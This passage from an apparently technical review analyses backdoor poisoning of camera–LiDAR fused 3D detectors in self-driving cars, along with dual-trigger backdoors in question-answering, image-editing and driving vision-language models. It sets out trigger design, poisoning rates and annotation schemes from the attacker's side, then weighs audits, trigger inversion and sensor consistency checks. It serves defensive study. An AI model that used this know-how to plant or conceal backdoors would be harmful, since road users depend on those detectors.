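In every row, the detector clearly depends more on LiDAR than on the cameras, even before poisoning. A LiDAR-only trigger therefore corrupts the sensor it already relies on most. Detectors built for missing sensors reach 35% to 43% with images alone, so the images contain much of the information needed, but TransFusion and BEVFusion can't use it without LiDAR.

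A detector that scores zero without LiDAR may still use its cameras. TransFusion loses 5 points without its cameras, and BEVFusion loses 10. An empty point cloud is also unlike anything in an ordinary detector's training data, so the detector's output may collapse for reasons that have little to do with how it weighs the sensors in a normal scene.

The last column is more relevant to a backdoor that hides one car, because the LiDAR still works in the rest of the scene. In this test, the mAP of CenterPoint, which uses no camera, fell from 56.2% to 28.4%, about what one would expect if half the objects had become invisible. TransFusion also lost about half its mAP, but BEVFusion lost only 5 points. TransFusion and BEVFusion look identical when the whole point cloud is missing, but BEVFusion's cameras can apparently make up for missing LiDAR evidence at individual objects. Joining bird's-eye-view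 maps does not guarantee this, since the other detector called BEVFusion fell from 67.9% to 39.2%.

These detectors were trained on clean data. A backdoored BEVFusion might still detect a car that returns no LiDAR points but miss the same car when it returns normal points plus a trigger, because a learned trigger counteracts the camera's contribution and missing points do not.

For the same reason, an attacker may be able to mislead a detector through a sensor that adds little to its accuracy. TransFusion keeps 92% of its mAP without cameras, but the printed patch that Cheng and colleagues computed still pushed its average score for the attacked vehicle far below the detection threshold. In the small model, a blank image sets $C$ to 0 and leaves the probability at 0.73, but if a malicious image could push $C$ to −2, the probability would be 0.05. Tests with missing sensors measure how much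 accuracy a detector loses without a sensor, so they do not put an upper limit on how far an attacker can mislead it through that sensor.

### Sensor dropout as a remedy

CMT is trained with sensor dropout, which withholds one sensor's data in some training samples. This is probably one reason CMT still reaches 38.3% without LiDAR. Park and colleagues also use dropout to train MoME's router, dropping the LiDAR a third of the time and the camera a third of the time. Dropout is an obvious countermeasure if a poisoned detector has become too dependent on LiDAR in general, but none of these studies tests it against a backdoor, so its effect on a trigger can only be inferred.

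If a detector trains with sensor dropout throughout, the effect of a poisoned sample with a LiDAR-only trigger and a deleted car box depends on which sensors are present. When the camera is missing, the network gets the trigger and the false annotation without an image showing the car, which should make the trigger easier to learn. When both sensors are present, the trigger helps the network fit the false annotation as much as it would without dropout. When the LiDAR is missing, the network gets a clean image of a car whose box has been deleted, which teaches it nothing about the trigger and makes it slightly less confident about cars in images.

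With MoME's dropout probabilities, the trigger is visible in two thirds of the passes over poisoned samples. An attacker could compensate for the other passes with a higher poisoning rate, and because each sample appears in many epochs, nearly every trigger would eventually reach the network anyway. In the small model, dropout slows the growth of $w$ but never reverses it. Dropout should therefore improve the detector's general use of the camera without removing the backdoor.

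Results on the coloured digits are more encouraging. Wu and colleagues raised accuracy from 45% to 74% with a dropout-inspired method that randomly alternated between normal training steps and steps that favoured one input. A second method, which tracked how fast the network was learning from each input and favoured the slower one, reached 91%. But the digits were correctly labelled, so learning from the grey images always lowered the loss. That isn't true of the poisoned samples in a dirty-label attack, which are mislabelled, so rebalancing might help more against clean-label poisoning.

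MoME's router is unlikely to send queries away from a triggered sensor either. It learned from samples in which a whole sensor was missing, and with no LiDAR data, it sent 92% of queries to the camera decoder. That share was 10% when LiDAR points were missing only from some objects, 6% on clean data and 1% in fog. A car with a LiDAR trigger has all its normal points and a few extra ones, so little in its LiDAR data would indicate a fault to the router.

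Dropout could also increase the risk from the camera. A detector that has learned to find cars from images alone gives image features more influence, and a camera-only trigger acts through those features. A developer who uses dropout to reduce LiDAR dominance should therefore also test camera-only triggers. Still, a detector that works with either sensor alone makes it easier to compare the two at run time, which is difficult when one produces no usable detections by itself.

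### How to measure a shift in general reliance

The experiment would train the same fused detector on a clean dataset and on a poisoned copy of it, then test both on scenes without triggers. Each test would run with both sensors, without LiDAR and without cameras. With mAP in place of accuracy, the utilisation rate gives a measure of imbalance for each detector:

$$d=u(\text{LiDAR}\mid\text{camera})-u(\text{camera}\mid\text{LiDAR})$$

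If $d$ is consistently higher after poisoning with a LiDAR-only trigger, the detector has come to rely more on LiDAR in general. In the clean results above, $d$ is about 0.92 for TransFusion and 0.33 for CMT. CMT would be better for this test because TransFusion already loses all its mAP without LiDAR, so poisoning can't increase that loss. Removing LiDAR points from individual objects would avoid this limit and more closely match attack conditions.

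The experiment also needs a third dataset with the same false annotations but no triggers. False annotations could weaken a detector's use of its camera even if it never learned a backdoor, and without this control, that would look like an effect of the trigger. Each dataset also needs several training runs, because Wu and colleagues found that the balance between inputs can vary from run to run. Repeating the experiment with a camera-only trigger would show whether the detector comes to rely more on whichever sensor is poisoned or on LiDAR in either case.

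The answer matters to a developer who has unknowingly received a poisoned dataset. If poisoning makes the detector rely more on LiDAR in general, an unusual imbalance between the sensors on clean scenes could be a warning sign, and the detector would also perform worse during an ordinary LiDAR failure. If it does not, a backdoored detector could score normally on every missing-sensor test.

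## Triggers placed in both sensors

An attacker who can't predict whether a fused detector will depend more on its camera or its LiDAR could put a trigger in both. Zhang and colleagues proposed this in 2022, but no one appears to have published such an attack on a fused 3D detector. Searches of arXiv and the web found only two backdoor attacks on camera–LiDAR detectors, *BadFusion* and *MOBA*. Chaturvedi and colleagues designed *BadFusion* for the image alone and *MOBA* for the point cloud alone. The searches were not exhaustive, and the review by Khan and colleagues can't rule out other attacks either, because its listed search terms cover spoofing and adversarial attacks but not backdoors.

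An attacker can design a trigger with a camera part and a LiDAR part so that the detector fails only when both are present, or when either one is. Experiments on other multimodal models suggest that the attacker may not get the intended behavior, because networks often learn one part of the trigger and neglect the other.

### Reliability and accidental activation

Let $q_L$ be the probability that the LiDAR registers its part of the trigger and $q_C$ the same probability for the camera. If the two are independent, the trigger activates with probability

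$$P_{\text{both}}=q_L\,q_C,\qquad P_{\text{either}}=1-(1-q_L)(1-q_C)$$

With $q_L=0.9$ and $q_C=0.8$, a trigger that needs both parts works 72% of the time, less often than either part would alone. A trigger that needs only one part works 98% of the time, since it can succeed even if one sensor misses its part. Real conditions such as distance weaken both parts at once, which would bring the two figures closer together.

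The same formulas apply to accidental activation. Suppose 1% of ordinary cars carry something that resembles the LiDAR part of the trigger and 1% carry something that resembles the camera part. Out of 10,000 cars, a trigger that requires both parts would then activate by accident on 1, and a trigger that requires only one of them would activate on 199. Accidental activation can expose a backdoor, and Zhang and colleagues' detector responded to a cardboard box in place of the cargo bag.

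In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) consider the lower chance of accidental activation the main advantage of requiring both parts of a trigger. Their argument is weaker for cars than for images paired with unrelated questions. An ordinary sign on a rear window can look like the trigger to the camera and also reflect laser pulses, so accidental matches in the two sensors are not independent. The rate of accidental activation could then approach 1 in 100.

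A trigger that needs both its camera and LiDAR parts stops working if the system loses or switches off one sensor. If either part is enough, the trigger still works as long as the remaining sensor registers its part.

### What the training data must contain

The attacker sets the activation rule through the annotations of samples that contain only one part.

| Trigger parts in the sample | Annotation for a both-required trigger | Annotation for an either-suffices trigger |
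|---|---|---|
| LiDAR and camera | False | False |
| LiDAR only | Correct | False |
| Camera only | Correct | False |

Without the last two rows, a network can fit the poisoned data by responding to only one part of the trigger, and Walmer and colleagues found that it generally does. They therefore divided their poisoned samples equally among the three rows and gave the samples with only one part their correct answers.

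Those extra samples leave the attacker with fewer false annotations or more samples to alter. At a poisoning rate of 15%, KITTI's usual training split has about 557 poisoned samples, so dividing them equally among the three groups would leave about 186 with false annotations. *MOBA* reached only 65% on MVX-Net with that many. Keeping all 557 would mean altering about 1,670 samples, or 45% of the split. The attacker might need to alter fewer, because one driving scene can contain several cars with different parts of the trigger, and the groups need not be equal. The extra samples would also help the attacker avoid detection, since two thirds of the altered samples would contain no false annotation for a reviewer to find.

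The small model of the detection score from the previous section shows why a both-required trigger is harder to learn. For a car that both sensors see clearly, the score with two trigger parts is

$$s=3-aT_L-bT_C-kT_LT_C$$

$T_L$ and $T_C$ are 1 when the LiDAR and camera parts of the trigger are present and 0 otherwise. With $a=b=6$ and $k=0$, either part is enough to trigger the backdoor, because one part alone lowers the detection probability to 0.05. A trigger that requires both parts needs $a=b=0$ and $k=6$, so the network has to respond to the combination. Without the product term, the best compromise is $a=b=2$. The detector then reports the car with probability 0.73 when one part is present and 0.27 when both are, so neither outcome is reliable.

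A fused network has layers that could learn the product term because they receive data from both sensors. Late fusion's separate detectors have no such layers, but the rule for merging their outputs can have the same effect, because it determines whether the attack needs both triggers or only one. Suppose the attacker poisons the training data of both detectors, and each then misses 90% of cars that carry its part of the trigger. If the system keeps a box that either detector reports, the car disappears only when both miss it, which happens 81% of the time, compared with 9% when only the LiDAR detector had a backdoor. If the system requires both boxes, one miss is enough, and the car disappears 99% of the time.

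Sensor dropout would interfere with a trigger that requires both parts. When training withholds the LiDAR data, a sample with both parts looks the same as one with only the camera part, but only the first has a false annotation. If the two kinds of sample were equally common, the camera part would come with a false annotation half the time. The network could still learn the correct rule for complete inputs, but its behaviour with one sensor would become less predictable. A trigger that works with either part creates no such conflict, so dropout would give the network more training on each part.

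### Fitting both parts onto one object

In each poisoned sample, the camera part of the trigger has to appear at the pixels where the LiDAR part projects, at the right size for its distance. Otherwise the detector learns a pairing that no real object produces. Some detectors also combine several LiDAR scans. In *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan and colleagues, 2026), BEVFusion used the current scan and nine earlier ones, so a poisoned sample for that setup would need a consistent LiDAR part in all ten.

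Some detectors attach image features to LiDAR points, and they discard most of an ordinary sticker because few points land on it. Aligning a reflective plate behind the sticker might strengthen the camera part of the trigger on these detectors, because the plate would return more points and each would pick up an image feature from the sticker. No published experiment has measured this effect.

The camera part of the trigger makes the poisoned data easier to recognise, because the wrongly annotated cars also share a visible mark, which suggests deliberate tampering rather than careless annotation.

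Work on adversarial objects shows that one object can affect both sensors. In 2021, Cao and colleagues introduced MSF-ADV, which uses a deformable 3D shape to affect camera and LiDAR perception together. Cui and colleagues alter the colours and shape of a simulated traffic cone and generate matching images and laser returns from it. They report that the altered cones suppressed detection in two fused detectors and one camera-only detector. These attacks leave the detector's weights unchanged, so they do not show that a network would learn a two-part trigger.

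### Both-required triggers in question answering

Visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image, provides the clearest test of a backdoor that requires a trigger in both inputs. Walmer and colleagues used a small patch in the image and the word "consider" at the start of the question as triggers. When both were present, the model was supposed to answer "wallet" regardless of the question.

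The image first passed through an object detector that the attacker could not change. The detector distorted or ignored the patch, but the trigger word reached the model intact, so the attacker's model tended to learn the word and neglect the patch. Optimised patches produced a clearer signal in the detector's output, which largely solved the problem. The table compares the best single-colour patch with the best optimised one. Each value is an average over eight training runs.

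| Image patch | Poisoning rate | ASR with both triggers | ASR with the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.1% | 66.7% | 45.1% |
| Single colour | 1% | 78.5% | 22.7% |
| Optimised | 0.1% | 91.1% | 1.3% |
| Optimised | 1% | 98.3% | 1.1% |

The patch alone activated the backdoor in fewer than 0.3% of cases. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only about one training sample in 300 had both triggers and a false answer, so a model can learn the rule from very little data. The 98.3% figure comes from the best of five optimised patches on a small model. Across ten model types and four object detectors, optimised patches averaged 91.8% and single-colour patches 77.2%.

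The object detector affects the patch in a similar way to how point attachment affects a camera trigger. If the similarity holds, a fused detector might learn the LiDAR part of the trigger but not the sticker. However, Walmer and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and can test whether it learned both parts before handing it over. An attacker who only poisons a driving dataset can't run that test because they never see the finished detector.

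### Searching both inputs for a hidden trigger

A trigger that requires both sensors is also harder to find by inspecting the model. Trigger inversion, one inspection method, searches for a single change that makes the model give the same answer to many clean inputs. If one is easy to find, the model may have a backdoor. When the trigger needs a part in each sensor, a search that changes only one sensor's input should find nothing.

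Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, therefore search the text and the image features jointly:

$$\min_{t,\,f}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(M(q\oplus t,\;D(x)\oplus f),\,\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is a clean question, $x$ its image, $D(x)$ the features from the fixed object detector and $M$ the model under inspection. The search looks for added text $t$ and a change $f$ to the image features that together make $M$ produce the answer $\tilde y$. It runs once for every possible answer and keeps the lowest loss. It changes features instead of pixels because the object detector might ignore a half-finished patch. A later step turns the recovered features into an image patch, which resembled the true trigger when that trigger was an optimised patch.

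Sur and colleagues measured how well the lowest loss separates backdoored models from clean ones, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For models with triggers that require both the image and the text, the joint search reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for a search of the image features alone and 0.46 for a search of the text alone. The joint search reached 0.97 for single-colour patches but 0.86 for optimised ones, so the patches that worked better for the attacker were also harder to detect. Some clean models also had very low losses, which would cause false alarms.

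To use this method on a fused detector, a developer would have to replace the text with a point cloud. The developer would also have to search for changes that shrink, move or remove boxes, because a detector does not choose from a fixed list of answers. Sur and colleagues trained their final classifier on hundreds of models known to be clean or backdoored, and the developer would need a comparable collection.

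### When one part does nearly all the work

An attack can use triggers in two inputs and still depend on only one of them. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, call this backdoor modality collapse. They studied InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits an image following a written instruction. They poisoned its training so that an image trigger and a text trigger would make it output a picture the attacker chose.

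They tested each input with no trigger, the image trigger, the text trigger and both. A score $v$ measures how much closer the output is to the attacker's picture than to the correct one, based on the cosine similarity of numerical descriptions of the images. The attribution of the image trigger is

$$\phi_{\text{image}}=\tfrac12\big(v_{\text{image}}-v_{\text{none}}\big)+\tfrac12\big(v_{\text{both}}-v_{\text{text}}\big)$$

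This is the average of what the image trigger contributes by itself and what it adds to the text trigger. Swapping "image" and "text" gives the attribution of the text trigger. The interaction between the two is

$$C=v_{\text{both}}-v_{\text{image}}-v_{\text{text}}+v_{\text{none}}$$

A positive $C$ means that the triggers achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects.

Across 18 combinations of triggers and poisoning methods, the text trigger's attribution was between 0.74 and 1.00, and the image trigger's was between 0.004 and 0.14. The interaction was always negative, from −0.006 to −0.22. The table gives the results for a poisoning rate of 5%, with both triggers in every poisoned sample. The last three columns, calculated from the published averages, show how much higher $v$ was in each test than without a trigger.

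| Image trigger and text trigger | Image attribution | Text attribution | Interaction | Image alone | Text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box, "mignneko" | 0.0045 | 0.9532 | −0.0086 | 0.009 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Eyeglasses, "anonymous" | 0.1063 | 0.8907 | −0.2185 | 0.216 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Stop sign, "latte coffee" | 0.0048 | 1.0033 | −0.0101 | 0.010 | 1.008 | 1.008 |

The eyeglasses have an attribution of 0.11 only because they have a small effect on their own. They add nothing once the text trigger is present, because it already produces the full effect. This also explains most of the negative interaction, since $C$ is then roughly the negative of the image trigger's separate effect. The negative value here indicates redundancy and doesn't necessarily mean that the triggers interfere with each other.

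Wang and colleagues also trained on samples with triggers in the image, the text or both, all with the attacker's picture as the target. This should make either trigger sufficient, but the image trigger alone still raised $v$ by only 0.01 to 0.23. The image triggers were learnable, since they succeeded in 61% to 78% of cases when Wang and colleagues poisoned only the images. Text triggers succeeded in 99.6% of cases when only the text was poisoned.

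The modality competition described in the previous section may partly explain the result, and Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that the text trigger dominates learning. It can't be the full explanation, because the text trigger can't lower the loss on samples that contain only the image trigger. Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation directly.

When every poisoned sample contained both triggers, the training data included no correctly annotated samples with just one. Walmer and colleagues used such samples to make the backdoor activate only when both triggers were present, so the collapse doesn't contradict their findings.

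The same issue affects an attack on DriveVLM, a driving model that takes camera images and written instructions. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine graffiti in the scene with an instruction in another language and intend the backdoor to require both. They report an ASR of 90% and a false positive rate of 0% on the larger version of the model. Their training objective contains clean samples and samples with both triggers, but none with only one. Unless the tests included graffiti with an ordinary instruction and a translated instruction without graffiti, the low false positive rate does not confirm that the backdoor requires both triggers.

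It is hard to predict which part of the trigger would dominate in a fused 3D detector. In the diffusion model, text triggers were clearly easier to learn than image triggers, but on MVX-Net the best LiDAR-only and camera-only triggers each exceeded 95% ASR in separate studies. An ASR measured with both parts present can't show which one dominates, because one part alone could produce it.

### The nearest camera–LiDAR result

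The closest published figure comes from *MOBA*. Chaturvedi and colleagues adapted BadFusion as a baseline, which had an attack success rate of 63.26% on MVX-Net, compared with 95.91% for MOBA's LiDAR-only trigger. At face value, adding a camera trigger made the attack much less effective.

The description of the baseline is ambiguous. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that they put the LiDAR trigger into the point cloud "alongside the corresponding camera images". This probably means that they also added a trigger to the images, since BadFusion is a camera attack. It could also mean that they paired the altered point clouds with unaltered images, in which case the baseline was another LiDAR-only trigger.

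Even if both sensors had triggers, the two attacks' LiDAR triggers may have differed. BadFusion's original procedure has no LiDAR trigger to simulate, and Chaturvedi and colleagues do not say whether the baseline used MOBA's reflection estimate or its distance adjustment. MOBA scored 16 points lower without the distance adjustment, half the gap between the two attacks, and might have scored lower still without either.

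The camera part of the trigger also lacked much of what had made BadFusion effective on fused detectors. It was a printed sign on the rear window, whereas BadFusion used a single-colour patch placed where LiDAR points are dense.

Chance is a less likely explanation. If the test set had 49 cases, as the percentages suggest, the baseline succeeded in 31 and MOBA in 47. If those cases are also independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 18 to 47 percentage points. But even a real difference may not come from adding a camera trigger, because Chaturvedi and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical attacks with and without one. They also report no test of the baseline with only one part of its trigger present, so it is unknown which parts are needed to activate the backdoor.

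The ranking of the two attacks depends on the measure. MOBA without the distance adjustment had a higher ASR than the baseline, but it lowered poisoned mAP only to 26.41%, while the baseline lowered it to 12.15%.

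## Checking the two sensors against each other

A developer who suspects poisoned data can compare the annotations with the sensor data before training, and a vehicle can compare its camera and LiDAR data while it drives. No one appears to have tested either comparison on a backdoored camera–LiDAR detector. The published tests of run-time checks concern spoofing, so the checks' value against backdoors must be inferred from how backdoor attacks work.

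### Auditing annotations before training

Dirty-label poisoning leaves the car visible in the image, so a camera detector trained on data from another source can search for cars that the annotations omit. When it finds one, a script flags the scene for a human reviewer. The detector was not trained on the poisoned scenes, so it has not learned to respond to the trigger.

Deleted boxes are the easiest to find this way. A box that has been shrunk or moved straight back from the camera still covers part of the car in the image, so the point cloud is a better test for both changes. LiDAR returns come mostly from a car's outer surface, so a box shrunk towards the car's centre leaves most of them outside, and a box moved 8 m back contains hardly any. Counting the points in a box doesn't require a trained model, so an attacker can't plant a backdoor in this check.

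Suppose the audit catches 90% of poisoned scenes and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, perhaps because annotators skipped a distant or half-hidden car. At a poisoning rate of 15%, KITTI's usual training split has about 557 poisoned scenes and 3,155 clean ones. The audit flags roughly 501 poisoned and 158 clean scenes, so about three quarters of the scenes sent to the reviewer are poisoned, and the reviewer should soon notice the pattern.

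Removing every flagged scene would leave about 56 poisoned scenes among 3,053, or 1.8%. That may still be enough for a backdoor, since the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues hid more than half the vehicles from a LiDAR-only detector by poisoning 2% of the samples. The lowest rate in *MOBA* was 5%, so it is unknown how a fused detector would respond to 1.8%. A developer should therefore treat a cluster of flagged scenes as a reason to distrust the whole dataset, rather than delete them and train on the rest.

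### Poisoned scenes with correct annotations

Such an audit cannot detect clean-label poisoning. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li added a cluster of LiDAR points to one car in 0.5% of the training frames and left the annotations correct. The LiDAR-only detector PointPillars then classified 73% of the pedestrians and cyclists that carried the trigger as cars.

The 73% rate depends on a lenient measure, which counts any predicted car within 3 m of the trigger if its confidence is at least 0.1. On SECOND, the rate was 47.5% even with 10% of frames poisoned and a radius of 5 m. It fell to 25.5% when the confidence threshold was 0.5.

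It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the poisoning. Parsons and Li optimised the cluster so that a separate detector would recognise a car in it, and they report no test of the same cluster on a detector trained only on clean data, which might make some of the same mistakes. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 15%, PointPillars missed more than 80% of people or reported them as cars in most settings, and this total varied comparatively little. A dense ball of points may hide a pedestrian almost regardless of the training data. However, the share of people reported as cars rose with the poisoning rate, so the poisoning probably contributes to that part of the result.

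The poisoned PointPillars also lost 6.1 points of clean mAP compared with the public model it started from. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this to the extra training, because a version poisoned with a random ball of points lost 7.7 points. However, both versions were trained on poisoned data, so isolating the poison's effect would require comparing them with a model given the same amount of extra training on clean data.

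Parsons and Li inserted the cluster into these poisoned scenes digitally, so nothing in the matching KITTI image corresponds to it. The cluster has 1,000 points, while KITTI's scanner, based on its beam spacing, would collect roughly 260 from the rear of a car 20 m away. A script could flag dense LiDAR clusters that have no visible counterpart in the image. If the attacker put a real object on the car instead, both sensors would record it and there would be no such discrepancy to flag.

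Parsons and Li discuss several defences without testing them, and none compares the point cloud with an image. They expect filters that search for unusual internal features to struggle, because every scene mixes the trigger with many ordinary objects. Cleaning up the point cloud before detection can remove returns from distant pedestrians and cyclists, who produce few to begin with.

### How a run-time check works

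A consistency check needs a camera detector and a LiDAR detector that run separately, usually alongside the fused one. A typical design would work like this:

1. Each detector processes its own sensor's data and returns boxes with classes and confidence scores.
2. The system projects the eight corners of every LiDAR box into the image and draws the smallest rectangle around them.
3. It measures how much each rectangle overlaps each camera box, pairs the boxes that fit best and rejects pairs below a threshold.
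4. It sets aside unmatched boxes that only one sensor could have detected, such as a car outside the camera's view.
5. It tracks the remaining conflicts and raises an alarm when one lasts for a set number of frames.
6. The vehicle warns the driver, slows down or switches to a fallback.

Late fusion uses the same projection and overlap, but when the sensors disagree, its merging rule simply keeps or drops the box, whereas a consistency check records the disagreement.

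The two detectors also have to work on data from the same moment. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) reports that cameras typically record 10 to 30 frames per second and LiDARs 10 to 20. A cyclist crossing at 5 m/s moves half a metre in the 100 milliseconds between two KITTI scans. At a distance of 20 m, a delay of one scan therefore shifts a box about 63 pixels wide by 18 pixels. This reduces a perfect overlap to 0.56, just above a matching threshold of 0.5.

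Fused detectors are also sensitive to timing. *Safety in Embodied AI* cites an attack called DejaVu, in which delaying the LiDAR by one frame reduced a fused detector's mAP by 88.5%. So a developer has to rule out a timing fault before treating a sudden burst of conflicts between the sensors as evidence of a backdoor.

### Keeping the detectors independent

Checking the two sensors against each other works only if the attacker's data has not trained both detectors to make the same mistake. Taking the camera and LiDAR results from two outputs of one fused network is not enough. TransFusion, for example, uses image features mainly after the LiDAR data has helped propose an object, so a LiDAR trigger could remove a car from both outputs.

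Separate networks can also learn the same backdoor if they train on the same poisoned scenes. Suppose the trigger is a real cargo bag that both sensors record, and the attacker deletes the bounding boxes of all cars that carry it. Both detectors can then learn to miss cars with the bag, the LiDAR detector from its shape and the camera detector from its appearance. If both do, neither reports such a car on the road, and comparing their outputs reveals no conflict.

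The risk is lower if the trigger exists only in the poisoned point clouds, because triggered cars then look like ordinary ones in camera images, and a camera detector would probably still report most of them. But the developer doesn't know which kind of trigger an attacker has used, so at least one of the two detectors should be trained on a dataset from a different source with separately produced annotations.

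Two common shortcuts would undermine this separation. If a developer uses the LiDAR detector's output to label images for the camera detector, the mistakes caused by the backdoor become part of the camera detector's training data. The camera detector might also reuse the fused detector's pretrained image network. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists several attacks that plant backdoors in pretrained image networks, and sharing a backdoored network could make both detectors fail on the same trigger.

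### Which attacks produce a conflict

The table assumes that the unaffected detector sees the car clearly.

| Attack | Only one detector responds to a trigger | Both detectors respond to a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | One box has no match, so there is a conflict | Neither detector returns a box, so there is nothing to compare |
| Resizing | There is a conflict only if the overlap falls below the threshold | Two similarly shrunken boxes match |
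| Misclassification | The classes differ, and often the box shapes do too | Both detectors return the same wrong class, so the boxes match |

The second column applies to both LiDAR-only and camera-only triggers, which differ only in which sensor the unmatched box comes from. The third column applies only if both backdoors cause the same error. If one detector misses the car and the other only shrinks its box, the check still finds a conflict.

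Resizing is hard to detect because matching in the image is tolerant. Treat the rear of a car as a flat rectangle facing the camera. The backdoor might shrink its LiDAR box to a fraction $s$ of the correct length in every dimension, or move a correctly sized box along the line of sight from distance $Z$ to distance $Z'$. The overlap with a correct camera box is then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{shrunk}}=s^2,\qquad \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{moved}}=\left(\frac{\min(Z,Z')}{\max(Z,Z')}\right)^2$$

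With a threshold of 0.5, the boxes match as long as $s$ is at least 0.71. At $s = 0.71$, the box has lost almost 65% of its volume, so it would fail the usual accuracy test for 3D detection by a wide margin. A car 20 m away still matches if the LiDAR detector places it anywhere between 14 and 28 m. A threshold of 0.7 narrows this range to 17–24 m, but it also rejects more correct pairs.

A check can close much of this gap by comparing distances and dimensions as well as overlap. The camera system must then estimate distance, for instance from two cameras mounted side by side, accurately enough to contradict the LiDAR.

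Misclassification usually changes the shape of the box. If the LiDAR detector reports a pedestrian as a car, the car's box overlaps the pedestrian's camera box by only about 0.35 when the car faces away from the camera and 0.15 when it is side-on. Both values are below 0.5, so the check finds a conflict even if it ignores classes. But a cyclist seen from the side is about as wide as a car seen from behind, so the overlap can reach almost 0.8. The check then has to compare classes too, which creates more disagreements in ordinary driving because a few LiDAR points are often not enough to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian.

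In principle, such a check would also work against *Mirage* at run time. If the camera detector outputs a pedestrian and the LiDAR detector outputs a car or nothing, the check would catch the mismatch whether the error comes from poisoned training or from the cluster of points itself.

### Tests of consistency checks

*Seeing is Not Always Believing* (Liu and Park, 2021) presented a consistency check called LIFE. According to *Navigating Threats*, a survey by Guesmi and Shafique (2024), LIFE matches the objects that the camera and LiDAR detect in front of the vehicle. It also compares distinctive points in the image with the LiDAR's depth measurements, and uses machine learning to compare each sensor's predicted data with the data it captures. Liu and Park tested LIFE on basic spoofing attacks with LiDAR and stereo camera data, and Guesmi and Shafique criticise the lack of a detailed performance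 analysis.

Only the object matching is likely to help against a backdoor. Comparing raw data can expose spoofing, because spoofing falsifies the measurements. A physical backdoor trigger is a real object that the sensors measure correctly, so the image and depth data are consistent and change smoothly from frame to frame. The error arises later, when the detector interprets the data.

This difference also rules out other spoofing defences. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes Shadow-Catcher and LOP, which look for LiDAR points that violate physical rules. For example, a real object blocks the laser and leaves an empty region behind it, while a spoofed one may not. A cargo bag on a roof passes such a test because it is a real object.

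Spoofing can also hide a car by removing its LiDAR points. In *You Can't See Me* (2022), Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues removed an object's points and tested three ways of fusing camera and LiDAR data on 200 samples that were easy to detect before the attack. When almost all of an object's points were missing, Autoware's late fusion always failed to match the object, whatever the overlap threshold. The attack therefore succeeds against a system that drops unmatched objects. If the camera still detects the object, however, a consistency check could raise an alarm when the match fails.

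A backdoor leaves the car's LiDAR points in place, which might help the check. If the camera detects a car 20 m away and the LiDAR has 260 points there but no detection, poor visibility is an unlikely explanation. The check could give such a conflict more weight than one where the LiDAR has no points. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

### Attacks that keep the sensors consistent

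*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that fusion makes simple LiDAR spoofing less effective, because the false object has no counterpart in the image. It also introduces the frustum attack, which avoids this mismatch by placing the false points in line with a real object.

By the formula for a moved box, a false car can be 8 m behind a real one that is 20 m away and still match its camera box at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles* describes the practical effect as making nearby objects seem closer or farther than they are. Hallyburton and colleagues attacked eight algorithms, covering three LiDAR-only and three fused architectures, and also tested existing defences against LiDAR spoofing.

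In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan simulated an attack on both sensors by pasting a car or pedestrian into a KITTI image and adding a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same place, 20 to 40 m ahead. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported an object of the right class, with a confidence above 0.5, that overlapped the intended position.

| Phantom | Attempts | Detected | Success rate | Mean confidence when detected |
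|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 200 | 176 | 88.0% | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian | 200 | 166 | 83.0% | 0.56 |
| Total | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0.66 |

Khan and Hasan conclude that consistent false data can defeat fusion. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they did not run an independent consistency check. They also report no control in which only the image or only the point cloud was false. Their detector is based on PointPillars, which normally uses LiDAR alone, and they describe a pipeline that attaches image features to the points. If the pasted LiDAR points were enough to produce a detection, the pasted image may have added little. The image's contribution to a result of 85.5% with both sensors would be small if LiDAR alone gave, say, 84%, but large if it gave 20%.

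This phantom would be hard to catch with a matching check, because the attack puts the pasted image and the false points in the same place. If each detector reports its half of the phantom, the boxes match. Other checks might still catch it, because Khan and Hasan add false points without removing the real ones behind them, whereas a solid object would block the laser. Two backdoored detectors can produce the same false agreement without this flaw, because the triggered car is real.

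The review by Khan and colleagues is one of two recent surveys that make broad claims about missing defences. In the abstract, they report an absence of defences that account for inter-sensor consistency. LIFE, from 2021, is a counterexample, but it is not among the 48 studies they reviewed. They also count 16 papers with defences designed for threats to several sensors or to fusion. Their overview marks the same number of papers as proposing fusion as a defence, which is a much weaker criterion than testing a consistency check. They add that authors often recommend fusion without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Consistency defences do exist, so the problem is a lack of thorough testing.

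*Safety in Embodied AI* claims that no one has proposed a dedicated defence against backdoors in spatial perception, by which it means 3D detectors and LiDAR segmentation. Parsons and Li describe two backdoor defences for point clouds, PointCRT and CloudFort, but both work on classifiers, which assign one label to a single object. A detector returns a varying number of boxes for a whole scene, so neither method transfers directly. The claim appears to hold for 3D object detectors, though it would be wrong if extended to point clouds in general.

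### False alarms

Suppose a vehicle compares 10 frames per second with 20 objects in each, and the detectors disagree about 1% of the objects in ordinary driving. If every disagreement sets off an alarm, the vehicle gets

$$10\times20\times0.01=2\ \text{false alarms per second}$$

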